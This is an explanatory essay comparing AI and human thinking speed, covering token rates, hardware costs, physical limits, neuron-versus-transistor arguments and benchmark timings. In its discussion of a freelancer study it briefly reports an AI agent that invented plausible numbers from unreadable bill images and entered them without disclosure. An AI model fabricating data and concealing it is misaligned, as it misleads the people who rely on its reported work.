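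OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a faster service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier flagship, on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI described this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. By October, GPT-6 Astra also had an Ultrafast version, which runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, gives its speed as up to eight times the standard and says that OpenAI used its own models to tune the software. Eight times Vercel's figure would be about 380 tokens per second.

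Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, a guide to SemiAnalysis's public speed tests, lists Kimi K3 at 220 tokens per second when it serves one user on Nvidia's B300 GPUs.

| Large model | Hardware or service | 2026 date | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | September | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | August | about 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Standard | August | 78 |
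| GLM-5.1 | Eight B200 GPUs with TileRT | August | 494 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ultrafast, on Cerebras | August | up to 750 |

Small models can run much faster, and hardware makes an even larger difference. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Gemma 4 31B* lists Gemma 4 31B at 35 tokens per second, about a hundredth of its speed on Groq 3 LPX. Artificial Analysis' *Groq* gives figures for two even smaller models on Groq's public service.

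| Smaller model | Hardware or service | 2026 date | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Groq's public service | August | 645 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Groq's public service | August | 891 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | February | over 1,200 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX | August | 3,431 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas, weights built in | February | 17,000 |

The fastest models are therefore far from the most capable. Gemma 4 31B scored 19 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, while xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 44 and wrote up to 58 tokens per second.

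Some of these figures are better evidence than others. Artificial Analysis took its own measurements, while OpenAI's figure of 750 is the most a user of its service can expect. Forecasts tend to be higher. Xie and colleagues believe the CS-3 can reach 2,000 tokens per second on leading models and the CS-4 nearly 4,000, but OpenAI's service on Cerebras offered less than half of even the 2,000.

Generating tokens faster also speeds up a whole task by a smaller factor than it speeds up the tokens. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that when Cerebras gave GPT-5.6 Sol a set of office tasks at both speeds, the Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times as fast. If its tokens really came 14 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that generating them took about 88% of the original time. The other 12% would have gone to work that the faster service did not speed up, such as running programs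 and waiting for their results.

### What speed costs

Companies charge extra for fast tokens. OpenAI sells a Fast mode, between Standard and Ultrafast, which its *Fast mode for API Customers* describes as up to 2.5 times as fast for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's Fast price at twice the standard one, with a 50% discount for slower service. A million output tokens therefore cost $25 with slower service, $50 at standard speed and $100 in Fast mode.

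Other companies have charged different premiums for speed. Willison noted in February 2026 that Anthropic charged six times the usual price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast. MiniMax, a Chinese company, charges double for high-speed tokens, according to SambaNova, which makes chips for fast models. These prices depend on both what customers will pay and what the speed costs to provide.

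Generating text faster for each user lowers a GPU's total output, largely because the GPU serves fewer people at once. A GPU that has read a set of weights can use them for every user in the batch, so extra users add little time until the arithmetic circuits are busy. With one user, those circuits are idle most of the time while data arrives from memory. In one test by Shan and colleagues, raising the speed for each user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut the total output of each GPU almost thirtyfold, from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

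The tradeoff between speed and the number of users served varies by system. SambaNova runs one MiniMax model at about 820 tokens per second when it sets up its hardware for speed, and at about 420 when it sets it up to serve more users. TileRT is an extreme case, since the version Shan and colleagues tested could serve only one user at a time on each server.

Wafers and other chips with fast on-chip memory require a large upfront investment. Xie and colleagues estimate that running DeepSeek-V4-Pro with room for very long prompts and 256 simultaneous requests would take about 40 Cerebras systems. These would cost more than $20 million and draw about a megawatt. Much of the memory would hold records of users' conversations, which grow with the number of users and the length of each conversation.

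Cerebras has reduced the cost by giving part of the work to GPUs. Reading a prompt takes a lot of parallel arithmetic, which suits a GPU, while writing the answer needs fast memory. Talpade reports that when Cerebras moved prompt reading to AMD's GPUs and kept the writing on wafers, throughput per megawatt rose fivefold with no loss of output speed. The company measured this on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones.

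### How much faster models could get

A Cerebras demonstration wrote a program in 1,500 milliseconds. Gwern Branwen's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests that combining many improvements, most of them untried, might cut this to 10 milliseconds, which is 150 times faster. This is an informed guess, and nobody has built such a system.

Many of Branwen's ideas would reduce the number of steps. A model with a much larger vocabulary could write a whole program in a few tokens. Designers could merge several layers into one wide layer, or train a model to do in a few passes what it now reasons out at length. Programming languages made for AI could use fewer tokens for the same work. Each of these changes might make the model less capable, so Branwen also suggests running several copies at once and keeping the best answer.

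Other ideas would make each step faster. Branwen suggested building the weights into the chip, running the chip at a higher clock rate with stronger cooling, and computing with light instead of electricity. Taalas has since built the weights into its chips. Cerebras took the second approach with the CS-4, which has the same wafer design as the CS-3. Gear Live reported that the CS-4 raises the clock rate from about 1.4 to 2.8 billion cycles per second.

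Heat limits how high the clock rate can go. A chip's circuits use power roughly in proportion to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is the electrical capacitance they have to charge, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock rate. Doubling the clock rate doubles this part of the power, or more than doubles it if the voltage also rises. Xie and colleagues put the CS-3 at 23 kilowatts and a rack of three CS-4 wafers at 125 to 135 kilowatts, or about 43 per wafer. At best, the CS-4 does slightly more work per watt than the CS-3.

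Branwen imagines a chip that runs at 100 billion cycles per second in a pool of coolant and would burn up at once if the cooling failed. At that rate, a whole CS-4 wafer would draw about 1.5 megawatts even if the voltage stayed the same, so a practical version would need a far smaller circuit.

A fast clock also limits how far a signal can travel in one cycle. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and signals in a chip's wires are slower. At 2.8 billion cycles per second, light travels 11 centimetres per cycle, less than the width of a Cerebras wafer. At 100 billion it travels 3 millimetres. Different parts of a large chip must therefore work on their own for many cycles between messages.

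Commenters on Erdil's post applied this limit to a giant machine. An engineer who works on AI chips had suggested giving every weight in a network its own multiplying circuit, so that the chip would never have to fetch weights or reuse a circuit. Another commenter calculated that 10¹⁵ such circuits, packed as densely as on Nvidia's H100, would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to cross one kilometre. If signals had to travel between all parts of the machine before the next cycle, the clock could not run faster than about 300,000 cycles per second, which is thousands of times slower than the clock of an ordinary chip.

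The engineer answered that modern machines do not share one clock. Thousands of separate chips could each run at full speed, with a group of them handling each layer and light carrying the results between groups. This removes the 300-kilohertz limit on the clock, but each step must still wait for any result it needs from the far side of the machine. If each of 100 layers had to send its result across a kilometre, travel alone would take 0.33 milliseconds per token, limiting the model to 3,000 tokens per second. A machine 10 metres across could generate tokens faster with the same chips, because its limit would be 300,000 per second.

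Existing systems are far from the limit set by the speed of light. A message takes 2 microseconds to get from one Cerebras wafer to the next, and light could travel 600 metres in that time. The wafers sit three to a rack, so nearly all of the delay comes from the electronics that send, convert and receive the message.

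## How large the speed gap is

Published estimates of how much faster machines think than people range from no faster to ten million times faster. The largest estimates come from comparing single components, such as a transistor and a neuron. When researchers timed AI systems and people on the same work, the AI systems ranged from about 90 times faster to more than 20 times slower.

### Ratios from transistors and neurons

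In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom puts the peak firing rate of neurons at about 200 spikes per second and the clock rate of a modern microprocessor at about 2 billion cycles per second. The processor's rate is ten million times higher.

That ratio would apply to thinking only if one clock cycle contributed as much to a thought as one spike. Bostrom does not claim that it does. He uses the ratio to explain why brains rely on doing many things at once and are bad at calculations that need many steps in a row. He also notes that signals move along an axon at up to 120 metres per second, while processors can exchange light signals at 300 million metres per second, 2.5 million times faster. For any two parts to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain could be no larger than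 about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow for the difference between a clock cycle and a spike. They start with transistors that switch a billion times per second and neurons that fire 100 times per second, which again gives a ratio of ten million. They then suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one spike. It could still do that work 10,000 times as fast as a neuron (1,000,000,000/(100 × 1,000) = 10,000).

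To reach the allowance of 1,000, Yudkowsky and Soares start with a simplified brain in which every neuron is either firing or silent. Hard-wired circuits could use the current firing pattern to compute the next one at about the speed of their transistors. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such a device probably could not do what a brain does, because real spikes vary in strength and fade at different rates. It also could not learn, since the wiring fixes its rules. They therefore imagine a spike whose strength changes 1,000 times along its path, with each change depending on the one before, and consider this generous.

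Their allowance covers passing on a spike, but not the cell's decision whether to fire. They would be surprised if that decision needed many more than 1,000 operations in a row, though they know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors it would take. If one spike took 100,000 operations in a row, the machine would be 100 times as fast as a neuron, and at ten million it would have no advantage. The result also depends on the time signals take to travel between circuits, which the calculation leaves out.

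The figure applies to circuits built to run human-style thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as a lower bound on one aspect of what is physically possible.

### Erdil's objection and the replies to it

Erdil had argued against this kind of reasoning in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, more than a year before the book came out. A model needs millions of clock cycles to write one token, so Erdil thought it made more sense to compare throughput.

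Erdil cites an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, about as many as one of Nvidia's H100 chips, while using 20 watts instead of 700. A leading model of the time needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token, so a computer with the brain's capacity could have run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Erdil concluded that models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He would accept that AI had become faster in an important sense if all the world's AI systems together did many times more arithmetic than all the world's people, who by that estimate do 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second.

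Throughput is good for comparing how much thinking two populations can do in a year, but not how soon a single thinker finishes a task. People speak at three or four tokens per second rather than thousands, so the brain evidently does not turn its total capacity into fast speech. Much of that capacity goes to seeing, moving and other work the brain does while choosing words.

Defenders of the 10,000 figure reply that it concerns serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Even if the work of one spike took a million multiplications, a machine with enough circuits could do them all at once if none had to wait for another. A multiplication takes around eight clock cycles, so 1,000 cycles allow about 125 multiplications in a row.

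In the discussion below Erdil's post, an engineer proposed building a circuit for every weight in a model. The engineer estimated that a model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, and thought the machine could run one to two million times as fast as a brain, assuming each layer takes one clock cycle. A later calculation in the same discussion, based on ten cycles per layer at the H100's clock rate, puts the advantage at about 175,000 times. The engineer did not expect anybody to build such a machine, because slower systems that share their circuits among many users earn far more from the same silicon.

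Another defence is based on power density. An H100 uses most of its 700 watts in less than a cubic centimetre of silicon, while a brain uses 20 watts in more than a litre. Defenders estimate that a chip uses about 10,000 times as much power per unit of volume, and the H100 figures suggest a ratio several times higher. Since every spike and every switch of a transistor uses energy, they take this as a sign of how much more intensively a chip uses its parts.

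The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that they are correct. A system's power density, the power it uses per unit of volume, is *n* × *E* × *r*, where *n* is the number of components in that volume, *E* is the energy each one uses when it changes state and *r* is how often it does so. The ratio of power densities equals the ratio of speeds only if *n* × *E* is the same for brains and chips, and there is no particular reason to expect that. The ratio of power densities also depends on whether the chip's volume includes its packaging and cooling.

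The two sides are mostly talking about different machines. Erdil showed that nobody can infer the speed of an existing AI system from its clock rate. This doesn't settle how fast purpose-built circuits could be. The argument from serial depth gives good reason to think they could be thousands of times faster than neurons, but it gives no estimate of how fast GPT-6 Astra thinks.

### Counting the steps in a network

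Counting sequential steps gives a fairer comparison with the brain than counting clock cycles. In a neural network, a step can be defined as one matrix multiplication that has to wait for the one before it. Erdil's typical model had 200 of these steps per token and wrote 50 tokens per second, so it completed 10,000 steps per second. At 10 milliseconds per neural step, the brain completes about 100 steps per second, so the model is about 100 times as fast by this measure.

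The gap is wider for faster services. OpenAI runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second in Ultrafast mode. If each token again takes an assumed 200 network steps in sequence, that is up to 150,000 steps per second, or 1,500 times the brain's rate. The true figure would be lower if the service produces several tokens in one pass through the network.

Chips with the weights built in come close to the ratio that Yudkowsky and Soares gave for purpose-built hardware. The Taalas chip runs a 32-layer model at 17,000 tokens per second. At two multiplications per layer, it completes about 1.1 million network steps per second, about 11,000 times as many as the brain. But the model is small, and its thinking does not match a human's.

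These figures don't show how much faster a machine thinks than a brain, because a network step and a neural step do different amounts of work. A single matrix multiplication can use 100 million weights, while only a small fraction of the brain's neurons fire in one neural step. Nobody knows how many neural steps would do the work of one network step.

The systems may also need different numbers of steps for the same thought. A person who speaks at 3.6 tokens per second has time for about 28 neural steps per token, while Erdil's model takes 200. The model completes 100 times as many steps per second but uses about seven times as many for each token, so it produces text only 14 times as fast. This comparison assumes that a speaker works out each word while saying the previous one, but people often plan a sentence before they begin it.

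The speed gap also depends on the assumption that each neural step takes 10 milliseconds. For Erdil's model, the gap would be only 14 times with steps of 1.4 milliseconds and 150 times with steps of 15 milliseconds.

Chess shows that a machine can perform steps much faster than a person and still be slower at a task. A commenter on Erdil's post recalled that in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed orders of magnitude more time to play as well as the best people. IBM's Deep Blue matched the world champion Garry Kasparov at normal speed, but it ran on a supercomputer. The programs examined positions far faster than any player, but they also had to search through many more of them.

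### Writing, speaking and reading

Output speed is a useful comparison because people and models both produce words. The human figures below are the average rates given earlier, converted into tokens.

| Human activity | Human tokens per second | Model at 50 tokens per second | Model at 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing at 51 words per minute | 1.1 | 44 times as fast | 660 times as fast |
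| Speaking at 160 words per minute | 3.6 | 14 times as fast | 210 times as fast |
| Reading at 238 words per minute | 5.3 | 9 times as fast | 140 times as fast |

Fifty tokens per second is about nine times the average human reading speed, though Erdil described the two speeds as not far apart. The ratio is largest for typing, partly because fingers take time to move.

Hidden reasoning can eliminate the speed advantage. If a model generates 50 tokens per second and writes nine reasoning tokens for every answer token, the answer arrives at an average of five tokens per second, about as fast as a person reads.

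In conversation, the wait before a reply matters more than output speed. *Ultra Instinct*, a 2025 essay on fast-reacting AI, says a large model takes about 500 milliseconds to produce its first token and a voice assistant takes 500 to 1,000 milliseconds to reply. People in natural conversation switch 5 to 10 times per second, which implies delays of 100 to 200 milliseconds. By these figures, a voice assistant takes 2.5 to 10 times as long as a person to start replying.

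More capable models can take even longer to start responding. GPT-6 Astra takes 3.4 seconds to produce its first token, so a person who began speaking after 0.2 seconds would stay ahead of it for about nine words. The model would still finish a long answer well before the person did.

### Office work, software and professional tasks

Output speed doesn't measure how many words a task takes or how good the result is. To compare these, researchers have to give the same work to people and to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

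*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared four AI agents with 48 hired freelancers on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands. Each task was given to three freelancers with relevant experience. On the tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, or were about 8.5 times as fast.

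That comparison leaves out the agents' many failures. Their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's. When one agent could not read the numbers in images of bills, it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. The agents also worked differently, writing programs even for design tasks that people did by hand, so part of their speed came from their method.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR attributes much of this speed to agents taking fewer actions, and some of it to faster writing. Agents often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they look up less. METR does not give exact times, because they vary greatly with the company that runs the model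 and with the agent's set-up.

METR's better-known figures, called time horizons, are based on how long tasks take human experts, not how long the agent runs. An agent with a two-hour time horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent may need much less time.

The cleanest comparison comes from a task on which the best agents matched skilled people. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., 2026) tested nine models on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The models analysed two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study with the same kinds of tools, and everyone's written explanations were graded on the same seven points. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 came within one point of the top human group on both programs. The best agents were 7.2 times as fast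 as people on one program and 4.2 times as fast on the other.

These agents also used a different strategy from people, who returned to the same parts of a program again and again. The strongest agents jumped around, fetched large amounts of code and rarely looked at any of it twice. This works only while the code fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Doria and colleagues examined 4,000 real programs and found that the share too large for a million-token window ranged from 1.9% to 39.1%, depending on the group. The measured speed-up may not hold for these larger programs.

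Checking an agent's work can cancel most of its speed advantage. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, used 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including preparing spreadsheets and presentations. Professionals estimated that a task took them 404 minutes on average, and other experts reviewed those estimates. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, taking about four and a half minutes. In blind comparisons, expert graders preferred GPT-5's work to the professionals' 39% of the time.

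A professional can ask the model for a draft, check it, and do the whole task alone if the draft is not good enough. The expected time is *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*, where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the checking time, *w* is the chance that the draft is good enough and *H* is the professional's time working alone. Checking took 109 minutes on average, and Patwardhan and colleagues used the 39% preference rate for *w*. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the professional finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. If the professional keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the work goes 1.39 times as fast.

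If GPT-5 had answered instantly, the speed-up from a single try would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14. A better model would help much more than a faster one, because the professional would redo less of its work.

OpenAI's older models also show that raw speed can be of little use. GPT-4o was 327 times as fast as the professionals, but graders preferred its work only 12.5% of the time, and trying it once would have made the professionals slower overall. The raw speed ratio fell from 327 for GPT-4o to 186 for o4-mini, 161 for o3 and 90 for GPT-5, while the quality of the work rose.

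The calculation probably underestimates the models. It assumes the professional redoes any draft that is only as good as human work, and it counts the time spent checking a model's draft but not the time a supervisor would spend checking a person's. Experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing drafts most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version. The models are also more than a year old, and better ones need fewer corrections.

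### Where machines take longer

Agents have been slower than people at operating ordinary websites. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as booking an appointment or applying for a job, on 144 live sites. People took a median of 266 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 593 seconds and Qwen 3.5 took 621, more than twice as long. These were the two most successful models, but they completed only 33.3% and 26.1% of the tasks. Some failures had little to do with thinking, since many sites block automated visitors.

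The gap is wider for very small tasks. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 exercises, each using a single part of a web page, such as a date picker or a table filter. People took 4.8 seconds per exercise on average. The fastest combination of model and set-up took 3.7 times as long, and the slowest 21.5 times as long. In most set-ups, an agent gets a new view of the page, passes it to the model and waits for a reply before every click, and this overhead accounts for most of the time when the task itself takes only a few seconds. The comparison favours people somewhat, because a person did each exercise twice and only the shorter attempt was kept.

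Delays do more harm when the situation changes in the meantime, as it does in the 20 games and 30 web tasks of *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). One task is to win an auction before it closes. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and AI agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded 72.0% of the time, and the best agent 31.7%.

To see how much of this was due to delay, Tang and colleagues also ran the tasks with the clock stopped while the model was thinking. Claude Opus 5 then completed 70% of the tasks, up from 14% with the clock running, and Gemini 3.8 Flash also completed 70%, up from 24%. With the clock running, the models usually produced the right actions, but too late. Speed alone was not enough, since one model that answered in less than a second completed only 8% of the tasks in all three of its attempts.

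People did far worse than the models on the web tasks, succeeding 7.3% of the time compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra, even though people could click sooner. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time than the models to understand long, unfamiliar instructions. An agent can therefore be slower at each action and still finish a task that a person runs out of time to do.

Agents can take much longer on hard problems. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open research questions from 15 papers. The median run took 19.5 hours for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13.9 hours for GLM-5.3, which were the two slowest agents and also among the weakest. On average, an agent's results were no better on the papers where it worked longer. The figures include no human times, so they give no speed ratio, but they show that high output speed does not guarantee a quick answer.

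The table gives each comparison as the machine's speed divided by the human or neural speed, so a value below 1 means the machine was slower.

| Comparison | Ratio | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cycles and neuron spikes | 10,000,000 | How often components can change state |
| Purpose-built circuits, with 1,000 operations per spike | 10,000 | A possible speed for brain-like steps |
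| Network steps at 50 tokens per second | 100 | Dependent steps per second, of unequal content |
| Network steps at 750 tokens per second | 1,500 | The same, with an assumed depth of 200 |
| Model output and human speech | 14 to 210 | Words produced per second |
| GPT-5 and professionals, before checking | 90 | Time to a draft that experts preferred 39% of the time |
| GPT-5 and professionals, after checking and redoing | 1.12 to 1.39 | Time to a result the professional accepts |
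| Agents and freelancers | 8.5 | Time on tasks that both completed |
| Agents and reverse engineers | 4.2 to 7.2 | Time to a similar understanding of small programs |
| Agents and people on everyday websites | 0.43 to 0.45 | Time per task, with most agent attempts failing |
| Voice assistants and people in conversation | 0.1 to 0.4 | Delay before a reply begins |
| Agents and people in games | 0.08 to 0.3 | Time between actions |
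| Agents and people on parts of web pages | 0.05 to 0.27 | Time for a few clicks |

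## How extra speed becomes extra ability

A faster mind finishes the same thoughts sooner. Whether it can also do things a slower mind can't depends on how it uses the time it saves and whether its way of thinking suits the problem.

### The fast-thinking dog

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the best-known argument that speed is not intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would take less than nine hours. He called a human-level mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and used "strong superhumanity" for something more, which he found hard to describe.

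Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, used the example of a dog to argue against runaway progress in AI. Silicon is faster than the brain, but a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh doubted that a higher clock rate could replace them.

Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed is a good argument against the idea that speed is enough by itself. It applies less to a machine that can already play chess or write programs, because such a machine can use the extra time productively. Vinge added that a dog's mind might achieve more at high speed if somebody cleverly rewired it first, so the fast dog is held back by the method it starts with.

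The same essay also illustrates the value of speed by comparing human thought with natural selection. Natural selection solves problems by trying out variations in the real world over many generations. People can imagine what would happen and discard bad ideas in their heads, which Vinge thought let them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Part of that gain comes from quicker trials, and part from people's ability to choose which ideas to try.

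### Whether speed counts as intelligence

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so a machine that only gets faster does not become more intelligent. On this assumption, an intelligence explosion could happen without a speed explosion, or the other way round.

For the purposes of the argument, Chalmers also measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, meaning the outputs a system produces or would produce. These two assumptions are consistent only if the timing of an output is ignored. Suppose two students use the same methods in a one-hour exam, but one works at half the speed and leaves half the questions blank. Their papers differ, even though neither student understands the subject better.

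In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked whether one program is more intelligent than another if both always produce the same output from the same input but one does so faster. He gave no simple answer and concluded that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw.

Customers can now buy something close to Hutter's two programs. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also comes in a version that runs 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If both versions give the same answers, it would be odd to call the faster one smarter, but someone with an hour to finish a job could get better work out of it by asking for more drafts or checks.

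In Hutter's analysis, the effect of extra speed depends on how fast a mind runs relative to its surroundings. If both become ten times faster, they interact as before. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each thing it observes and should make better decisions, but it receives less new information for each hour of thought. For example, a doctor who thought a thousand times faster would soon draw every conclusion she could from one blood test and have to wait for the next.

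Speeding up only the surroundings has the opposite effect, giving the mind more information for each decision and less time to consider it. Hutter suspected that extra information and extra thinking time both eventually stop helping. A mind with limited computing power can use only so much information, and there may also be a limit to what any amount of thinking can extract from a small amount of information.

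### More steps before a deadline

In one minute, a model that writes 50 tokens per second can produce 3,000 tokens of reasoning, while one that writes 750 per second can produce 45,000. The faster model can use the extra tokens to look further ahead, check its work, or start again after a mistake.

An anytime algorithm can stop at any point with a usable answer and finds better ones the longer it runs. A route planner, for example, might find an acceptable route in a second and a shorter one in a minute. Running such a program faster produces better answers in the same amount of time. Hutter notes that some of these algorithms would find the best possible answer to a well-defined search or planning problem if they had unlimited computation. On more complex problems, especially ones that involve learning, they tend to level off before reaching the best answer.

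A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) means considering about 35^*d* lines of play. A standard shortcut skips lines that cannot affect the program's choice, which at best cuts the number to about 35^(*d*/2), or roughly 6^*d*. Even then, each additional half-move multiplies the search time by about six, so a machine a thousand times faster can look only about four half-moves further ahead in the same time.

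Those few extra half-moves make a machine much stronger. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, tested versions of it that searched to different depths. Each extra half-move added very roughly 200 points on the Elo scale of chess strength, though the gains shrank as the search went deeper. A player 200 points ahead of an opponent should score about 76%. If searching one half-move deeper takes six times as long and adds 200 points, each doubling of thinking time adds about 80. At that rate, a thousandfold speed-up would add about 800 points, enough to score 99% against the original machine.

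The gains cannot continue at that rate forever, because there is a best possible way to play chess. In noughts and crosses, which Hutter gives as the extreme case, perfect play is so easy that a program that has mastered it gains nothing from running faster. Chess is too complex for any computer to search to the end, so programs can keep improving, but by less and less as they approach perfect play.

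A 2018 blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, uses computer chess to illustrate diminishing returns. Chess program ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while the available computing power grew exponentially. Because that trend reflects both better hardware and better software, it does not measure how much extra thinking time helps any one program.

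How weak these returns look depends on the scale. Every 80 Elo points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by about 1.6, whether the player is a beginner or a champion. Linear growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in that ratio. Walsh makes the same point about intelligence in general, since exponential growth on an ordinary scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one.

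### Longer reasoning in language models

Reasoning models use extra time to write more hidden tokens before they answer. *The cost of thinking*, an MIT News article by Michalowski, describes an experiment in which Andrea Gregor de Varda gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem. De Varda timed the people but counted tokens for the models, because a model's time depends heavily on its hardware. The models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer. Arithmetic took the fewest tokens, and puzzles in which the solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another took the most.

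If models write more about harder problems, their longest answers may often be wrong even when the extra reasoning improves their chances of being right. This makes it difficult to judge whether longer reasoning helps, so a fair test has to vary the amount of reasoning on the same problems.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *s1*. When their model was about to stop reasoning, their software could add the word "Wait" to make it continue. On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, this raised the number solved from 15 to 17. Making the model continue repeatedly eventually stopped helping, and the model could start to repeat itself.

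Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits a person has, and added irrelevant details. The Claude models they tested became more distracted by those details as they reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also led some models to rely on misleading factors when predicting students' grades from facts about their lives. The team chose tasks likely to expose such failures, so the results do not show how common these failures are in ordinary use.

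A better model can score higher even with much less time. OSWorld 2.0 is a test in which AI agents operate a computer. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, based on simulated delays. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Running the older model nearly twice as fast would have matched the newer one's time, but its score would still have been about seven points lower.

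### One long attempt or many short ones

A company with more chips can also have a model try the same problem many times at once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If each attempt has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one success is 65% with ten attempts and more than 99% with 50. This requires more throughput but not more serial speed, because no attempt has to wait for another.

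In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts help. On a set of real software problems, one model solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. Automatic tests could identify a working program among the failures, but many kinds of work have no such test, so someone has to recognise the best attempt.

The attempts also have to differ, because many copies that misunderstand the question in the same way are no better than one. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Branwen speculates that running ten copies of a small, fast model and using another to pick the best answer might work as well as a slower model about ten times as large. Branwen warns that redundant attempts spoil the method, and suggests training the models to produce more varied ones.

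Some problems require a long chain of steps, each building on the last. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds, on average, once in 1,024 tries. If the model can check each step before going on, it needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all. Extra copies could try each step in parallel, but they would have to finish one step before starting the next, so the proof would still take at least ten rounds, and only greater serial speed would shorten each round.

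Real systems combine parallel and sequential work. Several copies of a model can explore different ideas, compare results and then continue from the most promising one. Adding chips lets the system explore more ideas in each round, and using faster chips lets it finish more rounds in the same time.

### Acting before an opponent

In a contest, being slightly faster can bring a large advantage. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which firms' computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. A firm that is a nanosecond faster than its rival may win most of the trades and turn the rival's profit into a loss.

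When a share's price has just become out of date, several firms may race to trade at the old price before it changes. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. They most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, at most a thousandth of a 10-millisecond neural step, and accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The average race was worth only about half the smallest amount by which the price can move, but each large company's shares had about one race per minute.

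Winning these races takes little intelligence because all the firms can see the same opportunity. The advantage of speed depends on the exchange's rules. If an exchange collected orders for a tenth of a second and then processed them together, a lead of a few microseconds would rarely matter.

Speed can also let a machine see what an opponent is about to do. In rock-paper-scissors, a robot with a fast camera can see which hand shape a person is forming and play the one that beats it. When both players choose at the same moment, no strategy wins more than a third of the time against a person who chooses at random. The robot wins every time because it effectively moves second, and its program needs only three rules.

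In the video game StarCraft II, players build armies and direct them in battle in real time, so a player who can give many precise orders per second has an advantage even with a poor plan. In January 2019, DeepMind showed AlphaStar, a system that had beaten two professional players. Critics objected that it could give orders in bursts that no person could match.

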